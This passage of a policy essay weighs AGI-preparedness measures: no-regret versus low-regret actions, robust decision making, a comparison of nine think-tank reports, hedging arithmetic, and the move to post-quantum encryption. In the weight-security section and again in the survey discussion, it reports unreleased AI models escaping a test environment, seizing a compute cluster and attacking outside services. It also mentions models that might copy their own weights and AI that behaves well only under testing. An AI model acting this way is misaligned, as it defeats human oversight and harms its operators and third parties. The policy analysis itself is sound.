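Suppose the money for hardening could instead buy vaccines for the next pandemic, worth 3 points in all three worlds. Measured against that alternative, hardening scores −1, 3 and 2. It does worse than vaccines in the plateau world, so it is no longer a no-regret action, even though it makes the grid just as secure as before. The comparison is relevant even if vaccines belong to another department's budget, because the treasury has to pay for both.

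In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe several drawbacks of preparing too eagerly for early AGI. Money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules could favor large companies over startups or hinder the use of AI in defense. They note that nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Officials who think only about catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, because each additional one might prevent it.

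They propose looking for investments that are valuable in every scenario, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They say these should be priorities whatever officials believe about timelines. This doesn't fully answer their objection, since an investment can be valuable in every scenario and still be worth less than the vaccines. Their scenarios here also differ mainly in when AGI arrives (2030 or 2050) and whether it comes from a very different kind of AI. An action that does well in all of these could still do harm if, say, AGI turned out to be misaligned.

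Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time. If a testing center took four years to build and AGI arrived in two, the government would have paid for the center and received almost nothing in return. By the strict definition, the center is therefore a low-regret action rather than a no-regret one. It may well be a good investment, but officials should be able to see that it would be a poor one in some futures.

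When the budget is fixed, funding an action can be a mistake even if every action on the list passes the test. Suppose hardening costs $10 billion, the whole budget. Five smaller measures cost $2 billion each, and each scores 1, 2 and 2 across the three worlds. If their effects add up, the five together score 5, 10 and 10, which beats hardening in every world. Although hardening is better than doing nothing, it would then be the wrong choice.

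Most lists also leave out how much to spend on each action. The first billion dollars spent on infrastructure might be no-regret because it replaces equipment that any hacker could get into, while the tenth might be wasted on protecting systems that nobody is likely to attack. Fist and colleagues do name a figure. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and add that managing a coordinated response to automated AI research would probably take substantially more. Showing that the $84 million is low-regret would not show that the larger sum is too.

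Combining measures can also hide a loss. If the effects of hardening and the capability to pause simply add up, the package scores 1, 3 and 20, so it beats doing nothing in every world even though the capability to pause alone does not. This package is attractive, but a think tank could hide almost any modest loss the same way, by packaging it with something everyone wants. It is safer to test each part separately and then ask whether the parts work better together.

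### Robust decision making

Three worlds and four options fit in a small table, but real plans depend on many more conditions. RAND developed robust decision making to handle them. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were working on problems such as climate change and Eastern Europe's transition to market economies, and Steven Bankes, a RAND computer scientist, was trying to work out how imperfect computer models could inform decisions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

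Consider again the testing center that takes four years to build. Analysts using this method would work through the following steps:

1. They state the plan, the goal and the uncertain conditions. The goal might be to find dangerous AI models before developers release them. The conditions might include the number of years until AGI, the share of leading models that developers let the center examine, and how often its tests miss a danger.
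2. They write a computer model that calculates whether the plan meets the goal under any combination of these conditions.
3. They run the model thousands of times with different combinations, without first deciding which are likely.
4. They look for what the failures have in common. A statistical program might reduce thousands of failed runs to a short description, such as "AGI arrives within four years, or developers share fewer than half of their models".
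5. They revise the plan and run the model again. The government might hire private testers until the center opens and pass a law that gives the center access to every leading model.

The revised plan will still fail in some futures, for example if AI systems behave well only while someone is testing them. Analysts can then look for a further revision, identify an indicator that such a future is approaching, or ask officials whether they can accept the remaining risk.

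The scenarios here come from testing a plan and finding the conditions in which it fails. RAND's eight futures and CIGI's five existed before anyone tested a policy against them, whereas "AGI arrives within four years" is included because this particular plan fails in it. A plan with different weaknesses would produce different scenarios. This makes it much easier to explain what each scenario is for.

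*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, compares the method to preparing for the board game Othello. The player tests a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, in billions of simulated games. The player finds that the strategy does badly in the endgame and prepares something else for that stage. This is better than memorizing the most likely sequence of moves, because one unexpected move from the opponent would make that preparation useless.

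Unlike Othello, however, AGI policy has no fixed rules. If a model's equations are wrong, every one of ten thousand runs will repeat the error. The proposal also warns that if several think tanks based their strategies on one model, they might all fail in the same way.

Analysts can also unintentionally reintroduce probabilities through the range of assumptions they test. Suppose they vary the time until AGI evenly between zero and 20 years. A plan that needs five years to carry out will succeed in about three quarters of the runs. If the range is zero to ten years instead, it will succeed in only half. The choice of range affects the result much as a judgment about likely dates would, even though the analysts never made one. It is therefore safer to use the runs to find out where a plan fails than to report how often it succeeds.

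The method also does not fully avoid the problem of the added option. Lempert and Popper judge how well a plan achieves its goals by comparing it with the alternatives, so if analysts leave out a strong alternative, the remaining plans may look more robust than they are.

The armed forces could learn from their own experience with the method, which Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* to the mix of munitions the military should buy. It won't suit every decision, though. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, in *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, interviewed World Bank project leaders and others, reviewed the research, and concluded that no single method is best in general. The choice depends on how long a project will last, what it costs and how vulnerable it is. A government would have little need for thousands of simulations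 before approving a training course, but it might want them before committing to a national sprint.

Nobody appears to have published an application of robust decision making to AGI policy, though there are proposals to do so. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha 2026) argues that plans built on contested forecasts lead to either gridlock or overconfidence, and recommends testing strategies across hundreds of plausible futures. Its main concrete proposal, however, is a registry in which companies and agencies would file their planned responses to a common set of scenarios. The LessWrong proposal calls for software or a consultancy to do the modeling, and its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) takes a small step in this direction by varying the costs of AI risks across four intermediate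 scenarios and examining how those costs change the net benefits of AI to a country and to the world.

Part of the reason may be that think tanks lack the staff or money, which the LessWrong proposal treats as a serious obstacle. The subject is also hard to model. Military analysts can estimate how many missiles it takes to destroy a target, but they have no comparable estimate of how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the chance that AGI is misaligned.

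Narrower questions look easier to analyze. The same proposal sketches a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might block chip exports, block the supplies that the factories need, or invade. The factories might be destroyed, stay open under military protection, fall into Chinese hands intact, or stop because their workers stay at home. Beforehand, the United States might have taken any, all or none of three steps, which are building its own factories, stockpiling chips and offering residence to Taiwanese engineers. That makes 3 × 4 × 8 = 96 combinations, which are too many to work through in a workshop but easy for a computer to handle. Analysts could base much of a model on known figures for chip production and stocks, and use it to test whether a stockpile is worth its cost in all 96 combinations.

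## The actions that recur across national-security reports

Think tanks that advise governments on AI and national security recommend many of the same actions, but the overlap is smaller than their talk of no-regret actions suggests. Nine reports published between September 2025 and October 2026 give a rough measure of this overlap.

Six of the nine contain broad lists of recommendations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote one for CIGI, and two come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) advises the US government on spotting AI risks early and responding to incidents, while its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how it would affect competition with China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the full version of Fist and colleagues' 23 low-regret recommendations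 in August 2026. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) comes from a commission that included people from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. *Converging Risks*, a second report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), looks for policies that would hold up across several futures.

The other three each argue for one main idea. Jackson argues for resilience. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States should focus on spreading AI through its economy instead of racing to AGI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), which Winter-Levy wrote with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, advises countries that depend on American or Chinese AI.

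The table covers only each report's executive summary, key takeaways or headline recommendations. R means the summary recommends the action, and O means it advises against the action. M means it favors the action for some uses and recommends limits on others. A dash means the action is absent from these sections, which doesn't show that anyone rejected it. For example, Cass-Beggs and da Mota include emergency plans for a data center under one scenario but not in their summary, so their report has a dash for crisis plans.

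"Information" covers testing, reporting and other ways for a government to track advanced AI. "Rivals" means talks or agreements with them, and "crisis plans" includes rehearsing a response to a particular event.

| Report | Government expertise | Information | Model weights | Hardening | Biological defenses | Chips and energy | Talent | Allies | Rivals | Safety research | Faster adoption | Crisis plans |
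|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | – | – | – | R | R | – | – | R | R | R | M | – |
| Egan and colleagues | R | R | – | – | – | – | – | R | R | – | – | R |
| CNAS, on AGI and China | – | R | – | – | – | R | – | R | R | – | – | R |
| IFP | R | R | R | R | R | R | – | R | R | – | R | R |
| Atlantic Council | – | R | – | R | – | R | R | R | – | – | R | – |
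| FAS | R | R | R | R | R | – | – | – | – | – | M | R |
| Jackson | – | – | – | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| RAND, on diffusion | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | R | – |
| Winter-Levy | – | – | – | – | – | R | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Recommended, out of nine** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

No action appears in more than five of the nine summaries. IFP's list accounts for ten of the 40 R's, and without it no action would appear in more than four of the remaining eight summaries. The counts also depend on judgment calls. CNAS wants to keep American "resources and technology" from helping China's AI development, which the table counts as a measure on chips. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call for cooperation among all governments, which the table counts under both allies and rivals. A stricter reading would lower the totals for chips and allies by one each.

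No entry is marked O (opposed). Think tanks seldom use their summaries to tell officials which popular measures to avoid, so officials can't learn much about trade-offs from them. The two entries marked M (mixed) come closest to opposing a measure. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to promote reliable AI but limit its use in areas such as nuclear missile launch. FAS wants more AI in cyber defense, along with independent review and audit logs for high-risk uses.

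Recommendations on talent and safety research are surprisingly rare, probably more because of the question each organization set out to answer than because of how important these topics are. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, IFP recommended attracting "superstar AI talent" and funding ambitious research on reliability and security. Neither is a heading in its 2026 list, which is about the automation of AI research. Just Security, a website on law and policy, found that submissions to the same White House request converged on energy and infrastructure, export controls, domestic adoption and national security, as well as copyright and letting federal law override state AI laws. Biological defenses were not a main theme.

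### Finding out what developers are doing

AI companies know far more than governments about what their newest models can do. They also use models internally before releasing them, so an official who watches only public releases is likely to learn about a new capability late.

A government can get information by testing models, requiring companies to report, protecting whistleblowers, or sending staff to the companies. Egan and colleagues want to begin with voluntary cooperation and stronger whistleblower protection. They also want officials to draft a plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case companies stop cooperating, which they expect to become more likely as companies have more to lose from being open. Fist and colleagues point to a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly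 send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

This action depends on government expertise, because reports are of little use to an agency that can't judge them. For this reason, FAS makes technical capacity the foundation for its other recommendations, and both IFP and Egan and colleagues want to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Fist and colleagues would place some CAISI staff inside the leading companies, where they could see major research projects and how seriously managers take risk.

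This is one of the few actions with a cost estimate. IFP proposes $84 million a year for CAISI, enough for 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per position, which presumably has to cover computing and outside testers as well as salaries. Fist and colleagues also cite a suggestion of $50–100 million from another think tank, the America First Policy Institute. Egan and colleagues report that four companies (Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft) expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, about 3,800 times IFP's proposed budget for CAISI.

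The budget leaves out companies' compliance costs and the harm if sensitive research leaked. Fist and colleagues think the risk of leaks is manageable because leading companies in both the US and China probably already know the general technical facts. Even so, they would require companies to publish only information about how they manage risk, and would leave disclosure of the underlying science voluntary.

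Buying information at this price seems close to a no-regret action. If AI progress stalled next year, federal agencies would still need people who could tell whether the AI they were buying worked. The value of information in a more dangerous world is harder to judge, because early warning helps only if officials have the authority and the will to act on it.

### Hardening and the repair backlog

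Hardening software means finding a flaw, writing a fix, checking that the fix doesn't break anything else, and releasing it. Every organization that uses the software then has to install the new version. Attackers can still use the flaw against any organization that hasn't.

AI has made the first step, finding flaws, much faster. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. Fist and colleagues suggest that the US government might not have restricted Claude Fable, a more limited public version of Mythos, after its release if code had been highly secure at the start of 2026 and experts had been able to patch new flaws quickly.

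How a government should spend its money therefore depends on how fast software maintainers can fix flaws. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 200, so the backlog grows by 800 a month. If the government pays to double the search, the backlog grows by 1,800 a month instead. The extra searching helps if it turns up more dangerous flaws for maintainers to fix first. Otherwise, it only adds to a list of unfixed flaws that would be very useful to an attacker who obtained it.

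A recommendation to "harden infrastructure" could therefore be good or bad value depending on which step gets the money. Two of the proposals that Fist and colleagues favor do address repair. Operation Patchlight would be a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source code, which much critical infrastructure relies on. It would give defenders free computing power and AI security tools, and coordinate AI companies with the code's maintainers. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws without maintainers having to fix each one.

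The Great Refactor and Operation Patchlight would both still need people to check the results. An AI translation of code that changes how a program behaves in one rare case could shut down a power plant, just as a hacker could. Operators also often put off updates because they can't easily stop the equipment. Fist and colleagues expect the Great Refactor to save billions of dollars in cybersecurity costs, but their list doesn't include a price for either project.

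They also recommend starting with companies whose failure would expose many others. Cloud providers and firms that run other companies' computer systems often hold passwords and access keys for thousands of customers, so an attacker who breaks into one provider can use them to break into its customers' systems. This seems a sensible way to use limited repair capacity.

The need is urgent because attackers will have the same tools. In August, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese and freely downloadable models were about eight months behind the leading American ones. On that estimate, Chinese organizations would be able to use a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, leaving the US about four months to prepare. A three-year program is too slow for that deadline, although it would help against later models.

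Biological defenses have a similar problem. Fist and colleagues argue that an attacker mainly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, masks and drugs, which take much longer to provide. They concede that as of mid-2025 AI had given novices no significant measured help in making biological weapons, although models have improved since. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater, travelers and hospital samples. The system would also help against natural pandemics, so it would be useful even if no one ever uses AI to design a virus.

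### Jackson's case for resilience

Repairing software helps prevent damage, but Jackson argues that countries also need to get better at withstanding and recovering from AI incidents, because some will happen whatever developers do. The argument draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow describes systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and which leave little time to respond when something fails. Perrow thought ordinary safety devices couldn't prevent every accident in such systems.

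Companies are now adding AI agents, which act without waiting for a person's approval, to such systems. Jackson lists early incidents in which agents leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Most such accidents will be far smaller than a national catastrophe, but the harm could add up. Jackson therefore wants governments to judge an AI strategy by its net benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. By that measure, a country could reach AGI first and still lose the longer race by handling AI badly.

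Invented figures show how this could happen. Two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI. The first gets it two years earlier but loses 40 a year to accidents, while the second loses 20. When the second country starts, it is behind by 2 × 60 = 120. It then closes the gap by 20 a year and catches up after six years.

In this example, resilience costs nothing. If the second country has to spend 15 a year on resilience, it gains only 5 a year and needs 24 years to catch up. Jackson's claim that even a modest advantage in resilience could decide the race therefore depends heavily on how much resilience costs. The claim also assumes that the first country can't use its head start to make its lead permanent, for example by using AGI to build still better AI or to disable its rival's systems.

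Jackson's four scenarios all assume large benefits from AI, but none reaches radical abundance or human extinction. In the milder scenarios, resilience mostly protects profits. In the harsher ones, where failures spread through supply chains and infrastructure, it could determine whether some organizations or even countries survive. Jackson claims less for resilience at the extremes, where there would be either very few accidents to recover from or nobody left to recover. Resilience could therefore well be a no-regret action within the four scenarios, but it is only low-regret if the set includes those extremes.

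Jackson's proposal has the advantage of not depending on federal policymakers agreeing about AGI. It draws on civil defense and on preparations against terrorism after September 11, 2001, and offers options for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators, and local, state and national governments. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients without its computers is better prepared for an AI accident, an AI-assisted attack or an ordinary power cut.

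### Keeping model weights from being stolen

Only IFP and FAS include model security in their summaries, which is odd because much else depends on it. For example, a government that restricts chip sales to keep its lead could lose much of the benefit if a rival copied the finished model.

Weights are difficult to protect because the chips running the model need them to answer every request. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping fewer copies, encrypting them, limiting which employees have access, and requiring two people to approve any transfer. They can also run the model on hardware that keeps the weights encrypted except while the chip is using them.

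Another defense relies on the size of the file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the data center lets out no more than one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need a million seconds, or almost 12 days, to copy it. A thousand-word answer is only about six kilobytes, so the same connection could carry more than 150 answers a second. A popular chatbot would need a far looser limit, so this defense works best for models that a company uses only internally, which are often the most valuable.

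IFP wants defense and intelligence agencies to agree on security guidelines with CAISI and test them in a government facility. Fist and colleagues also want intelligence agencies to help companies monitor their software, restrict what each employee can see, and mislead spies. They include AI agents among the possible thieves. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters, and attacked outside services. An AI that can do that might also be able to copy its own weights, so measures against foreign spies could help contain it.

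Securing a model's weights doesn't stop a rival from training its own model on the first model's answers, a practice called distillation. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that preventing distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, which they put at about eight months now. IFP's and FAS's summaries don't give a cost for protecting weights, and much of it would be hard to measure because it would come from researchers working more slowly under tighter rules. Weight security is a low-regret action rather than a no-regret one, because if AI progress stalled and cheap models caught up anyway, much of that effort would have protected something of little value.

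### Chips, energy and allies

The reports that recommend action on chips and energy differ on export controls. IFP recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and more electricity and data centers at home. The Atlantic Council also recommends more domestic power, along with more domestic manufacturing, but prefers "calibrated" export controls.

Fist and colleagues think the present controls fall short. The US and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American companies have access to only about ten times as much as Chinese companies. They attribute the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foundries that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that let Chinese developers rent chips abroad. They estimate that closing these gaps could raise the advantage to well over 100 times and add several months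 to the American lead. If the US also acted against distillation and theft and built more data centers at home, they estimate the lead could grow to more than two years.

These estimates measure the benefit in months, and officials would have to weigh that benefit against lost sales and the chance that China would build its own chip industry faster. Whether a longer lead makes anyone safer also depends on what the leading country does with the extra time. New power stations carry less risk, because factories and households can use the electricity if AI needs less than expected. A specialized data center is harder to repurpose.

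Winter-Levy and colleagues give a different reason why the supply chain matters. They describe four possible worlds, defined by how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives, and conclude that in almost all of them a middle power benefits from controlling something the leading AI countries need. In their "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large, the US has both the means and the motive to keep its best models to itself, and a country that makes an essential part could bargain for access.

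Recent events support their concern. In 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. Washington later lifted the restriction, but its allies had already learned how quickly they could lose access.

Winter-Levy and colleagues point to Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s as big bets that succeeded. Both examples were chosen after they had succeeded. A fair test of such bets would also include countries that spent heavily on industries that never gave them leverage.

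The same action can be no-regret for one country and harmful to another. If a middle power gains control of an essential component, it becomes safer from an American cutoff, but the US becomes more dependent on that country. IFP would count new foreign leverage over American AI as a loss if that leverage weakened export controls.

This also complicates the advice to work with allies. The five reports that give it recommend different kinds of cooperation. Egan and colleagues want countries to harmonize their policies on AI risks, IFP wants national AI institutes to develop guidelines and verification technology together, and the Atlantic Council wants a shared set of chips, models and standards that can compete with China's. Allies have less reason to adopt American technology if Washington might cut them off, so the Atlantic Council's proposal probably requires binding promises about access.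 These promises would take away some of the US's freedom of action, even though diplomacy itself costs little.

### Six strategies and their shared first steps

Some of these disagreements are about goals. Mazarr and Agachi argue that the US has plans for AI technology but no comprehensive national strategy for the changes it will bring, and they compare six archetypal strategies that could contribute to one. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of their paper written by ChatGPT, describes the six as follows:

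- **Technology leadership** would keep the US ahead in models and chips while developing them responsibly.
- **Domestic diffusion** would try to win by using AI throughout the economy, even if others invent some of it.
- **Global network predominance** would make other countries rely on American chips, cloud services and data centers.
- **Domestic safety and alignment** would aim to prevent catastrophes through safety institutions, licensing of models and rapid response.
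- **Shared benefits for Americans** would judge success by jobs, health care, education and daily life.
- **Shared benefits for the world** would apply AI to problems such as disease and poverty abroad, partly to strengthen American influence.

A measure that suits one strategy can work against another. Tight export controls help the United States lead in technology, but they make it harder to get the rest of the world to rely on American chips. Requiring licenses for AI models could prevent a dangerous release, but it could also slow the spread of AI through the economy.

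Mazarr and Agachi conclude with several no-regret steps, which they offer as the initial foundations of a comprehensive strategy. This justification differs from the one in the climate literature, where an action has to be worthwhile in several possible climates. Because the steps are meant to support whichever strategy the government later chooses, each should be judged by whether it would be useful under all six strategies.

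Government expertise in AI easily passes this test. Officials could use it to compare American models with Chinese ones, choose tools for public services, reassure foreign buyers, or investigate an accident. Export controls fail the test because they conflict with at least one of the strategies.

The test is useful because it lets officials begin before they agree on goals, which may take years. But a step could fit all six strategies and still turn out badly in some futures. For instance, all six could include a large program to train workers in today's AI tools, and much of that training would be wasted if the tools changed completely within two years. To call a step no-regret in the strict sense, officials would have to test it against each combination of goal and possible world. With six strategies and Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, that makes 48 combinations for each step.

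RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists five steps from Mazarr's separate work on what countries need to do to succeed in the AI era. The steps are for governments to build their own AI competence, spread AI skills through society, improve the information environment, combine AI with reforms that reduce bureaucracy, and support uses of AI that widen opportunity. Most of these would be worth doing even if AGI never arrived, although reducing bureaucracy is hard. But they would do little to stop an engineered virus or the theft of a model.

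The six strategies don't cover every view of what the US should want. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, questions the belief that an AI arms race will define the century and could be decided as early as 2030, and it argues for restraint. An official persuaded by that argument would want to test each proposed step against a less ambitious foreign policy as well as the six strategies.

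## Hedging against short timelines

Many of the measures think tanks recommend are hedges against early AGI. An official who doubts that AGI will come soon may still have good reason to pay for some of them, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The hard part is deciding which hedges to fund, how much to spend and when.

### The price of a hedge

On average, a hedge is worth buying when

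probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the hedge.

If early AGI led to attacks that did $500 billion of damage, a $2 billion program that prevented 5 percent of the damage would save $25 billion. The program would therefore break even if the probability of such attacks were 2 ÷ 25, or 8 percent.

That 8 percent is the probability of the damage, which is lower than the probability of early AGI. An official who sees a 20 percent chance of early AGI, and a 40 percent chance that it would lead to these attacks, has reached exactly 8 percent. Using the 20 percent in the formula instead would overstate the program's value by a factor of 2.5.

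The share of damage prevented is usually the least reliable number, and nobody has a good estimate of it for most of the measures on think tanks' lists. If the program prevented only 2 percent of the damage, it would break even at 20 percent instead of 8. But many hedges do some good even if AGI comes late. If this program also saved banks and power companies $1 billion by stopping ordinary criminals, its net cost would halve and it would break even at 4 percent.

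Homeowners typically pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back, because losing a house would ruin them. Governments can reason the same way about disasters from which their countries might not recover, and hedge against them even when the probability is somewhat below the break-even point.

### What security officials expect

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gives some idea of the probabilities American officials have in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Eighty-seven percent of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

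Sixty-three percent of them expect AGI-like systems to exist by 2032, and 80 percent expect them by 2035. They expect systems resembling superintelligence roughly five years after that. For most of these people, preparing for AGI in 2032 is therefore ordinary planning. A hedge would be preparing for AGI in 2028, or for a world in which it still hasn't arrived in 2045 and the intelligence agencies regret having stopped training human analysts.

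Respondents also estimated the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. This disagreement may matter less for a decision about hedging than it seems to. If a loss of control would cause the $500 billion loss in the example, everyone in that middle half could agree to fund the program, because their estimates all exceed the 8 percent at which it breaks even. But an AI can escape human control and do far less damage than that, as OpenAI's models did in July.

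The sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue, a possibility that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. IST recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, and more than 93 percent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. All were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on AI risks, supported the project. The survey is fairly good evidence that short timelines are a common view among American security officials who follow AI, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

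### A five percent chance

Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that it is reasonable to doubt that AGI or superintelligence will arrive within five years, but they think it would be imprudent for governments to remain unprepared. Their argument would apply even to an official who puts the chance at five percent.

A 5 percent chance of early AGI would not justify the $2 billion program. Even if early AGI were certain to cause the damage, the expected saving would be 5 percent of $25 billion, or $1.25 billion. That chance could justify a cheaper measure. Suppose $100 million of crisis planning would prevent 1 percent of the $500 billion loss, or $5 billion. The planning breaks even if the damage has a 2 percent chance of occurring. If early AGI has only a 50 percent chance of causing the damage, the overall chance is 2.5 percent, so the planning is still worth its cost.

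Cass-Beggs and da Mota could fairly reply that $500 billion is far too low, since the risks they list include global tyranny and human extinction. If the loss were $50 trillion, the $2 billion program would break even at 0.08 percent. But with a loss that large, almost any program passes this test, including programs that work against each other. A general who wants a national sprint to AGI and a diplomat who wants the power to pause training runs can both cite the five percent.

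In the formula, two hedges against the same disaster have the same probability and size of loss, so their ranking depends only on how much of the loss each prevents per dollar. The five percent figure therefore can't settle the dispute between officials who already accept the danger and have to choose between programs.

The share of the loss that a hedge prevents also depends on who is acting. Canada can't stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments in this position to lay the foundations for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later. This would mainly take diplomats, lawyers and some technical work on verification, so it would be cheap, and it could be very useful if a serious accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing. It seems worth doing even at a low probability. They also propose that nobody be allowed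 to develop AGI until a legitimate process has approved it. This would prevent much more of the loss, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

### Waiting for a warning

Officials can also put off the decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value as wilderness was uncertain. Because development couldn't be undone, waiting would let people learn more before committing to it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes waiting valuable, so an irreversible project can be a mistake even if its expected benefits exceed its costs.

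Money spent on a hedge is usually hard to recover, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose a hedge costs 10 now and yields 40 if AGI comes early, which has a probability of 0.3. Acting now is worth

0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2.

The government could instead wait for a warning and then pay 15, because hurried work costs more. If the warning comes in time, the gain is 40 − 15 = 25. Let *q* be the chance that a warning comes in time, given that AGI is coming early. Waiting is then worth

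0.3 × 25 × *q* = 7.5*q*.

Waiting is worth more than 2 whenever *q* is above about 27 percent, so the government should wait unless the chance of a late warning exceeds about 73 percent. If that chance is 60 percent, for example, waiting is worth 3, even though the warning will probably come too late.

The case for waiting is weaker if AGI is more likely to come early. At a probability of 0.5, acting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 12.5*q*, so the government should act now if the chance of a late warning is more than 20 percent. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the government would act as soon as the warning arrives, which many officials doubt. In the IST survey, 59 percent of respondents named speed of response as the most significant gap in defending against AI threats.

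Paying for part of the hedge is often the best choice. Suppose the probability of early AGI is again 0.3 and *q* is only 20 percent. Waiting is then worth 1.5, slightly less than acting now. But by spending 2 to finish the designs, permits and contracts in advance, the government might raise its chance of completing the work in time from 20 to 60 percent. That would be worth 7.5 × 0.6 − 2 = 2.5, more than either waiting or acting now.

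Arrow and Fisher's argument can also favor acting early. In their example, waiting kept the area wild, while building on it couldn't be undone. But if a government waits to protect a model's weights, they may be stolen, and it can't reverse the theft in any useful sense. By the same logic, it can be worth paying for the ability to pause a training run before anyone knows whether the country will want to use that ability.

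### Lead time and the switch in encryption

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether an organization has time to replace its encryption. Let *x* be the number of years its secrets must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to install new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. The organization is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

A spy can store an intercepted message today and read it years later. The National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of the US government's most sensitive networks, said in a December press release that adversaries were already doing this (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

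Suppose a ministry's secrets must last five years, switching to new encryption will take four, and it expects the old encryption to hold for 12. The ministry needs 5 + 4 = 9 years, so it has three to spare. If a mathematician then finds a shortcut that cuts the 12 years to three, the ministry is six years late. Even if it could switch overnight, spies could read messages they had already stored up to two years before the secrets in them expired.

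Until recently, planners mostly thought of *z* as the time until someone built a powerful quantum computer. On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners and operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist such a computer. It cited both the quantum threat and recent discoveries by AI companies. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued the same day with seven other companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch.

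Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. But they point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, so an organization can no longer safely assume that *z* depends on progress in quantum hardware.

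It has more control over *y*. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030, and that Google set itself a target of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. A cut that large suggests that much of the planned time reflected low priority rather than technical necessity. Still, two young software companies can probably move faster than a power company with equipment that nobody can update. In its advisory, the NSA tells organizations to decide what to do about such equipment.

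The episode shows the value of hedging. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for new encryption methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, mainly out of concern about quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported don't affect them. If NIST had waited for a warning, organizations would now know to abandon the old encryption but would have no tested standard to replace it.

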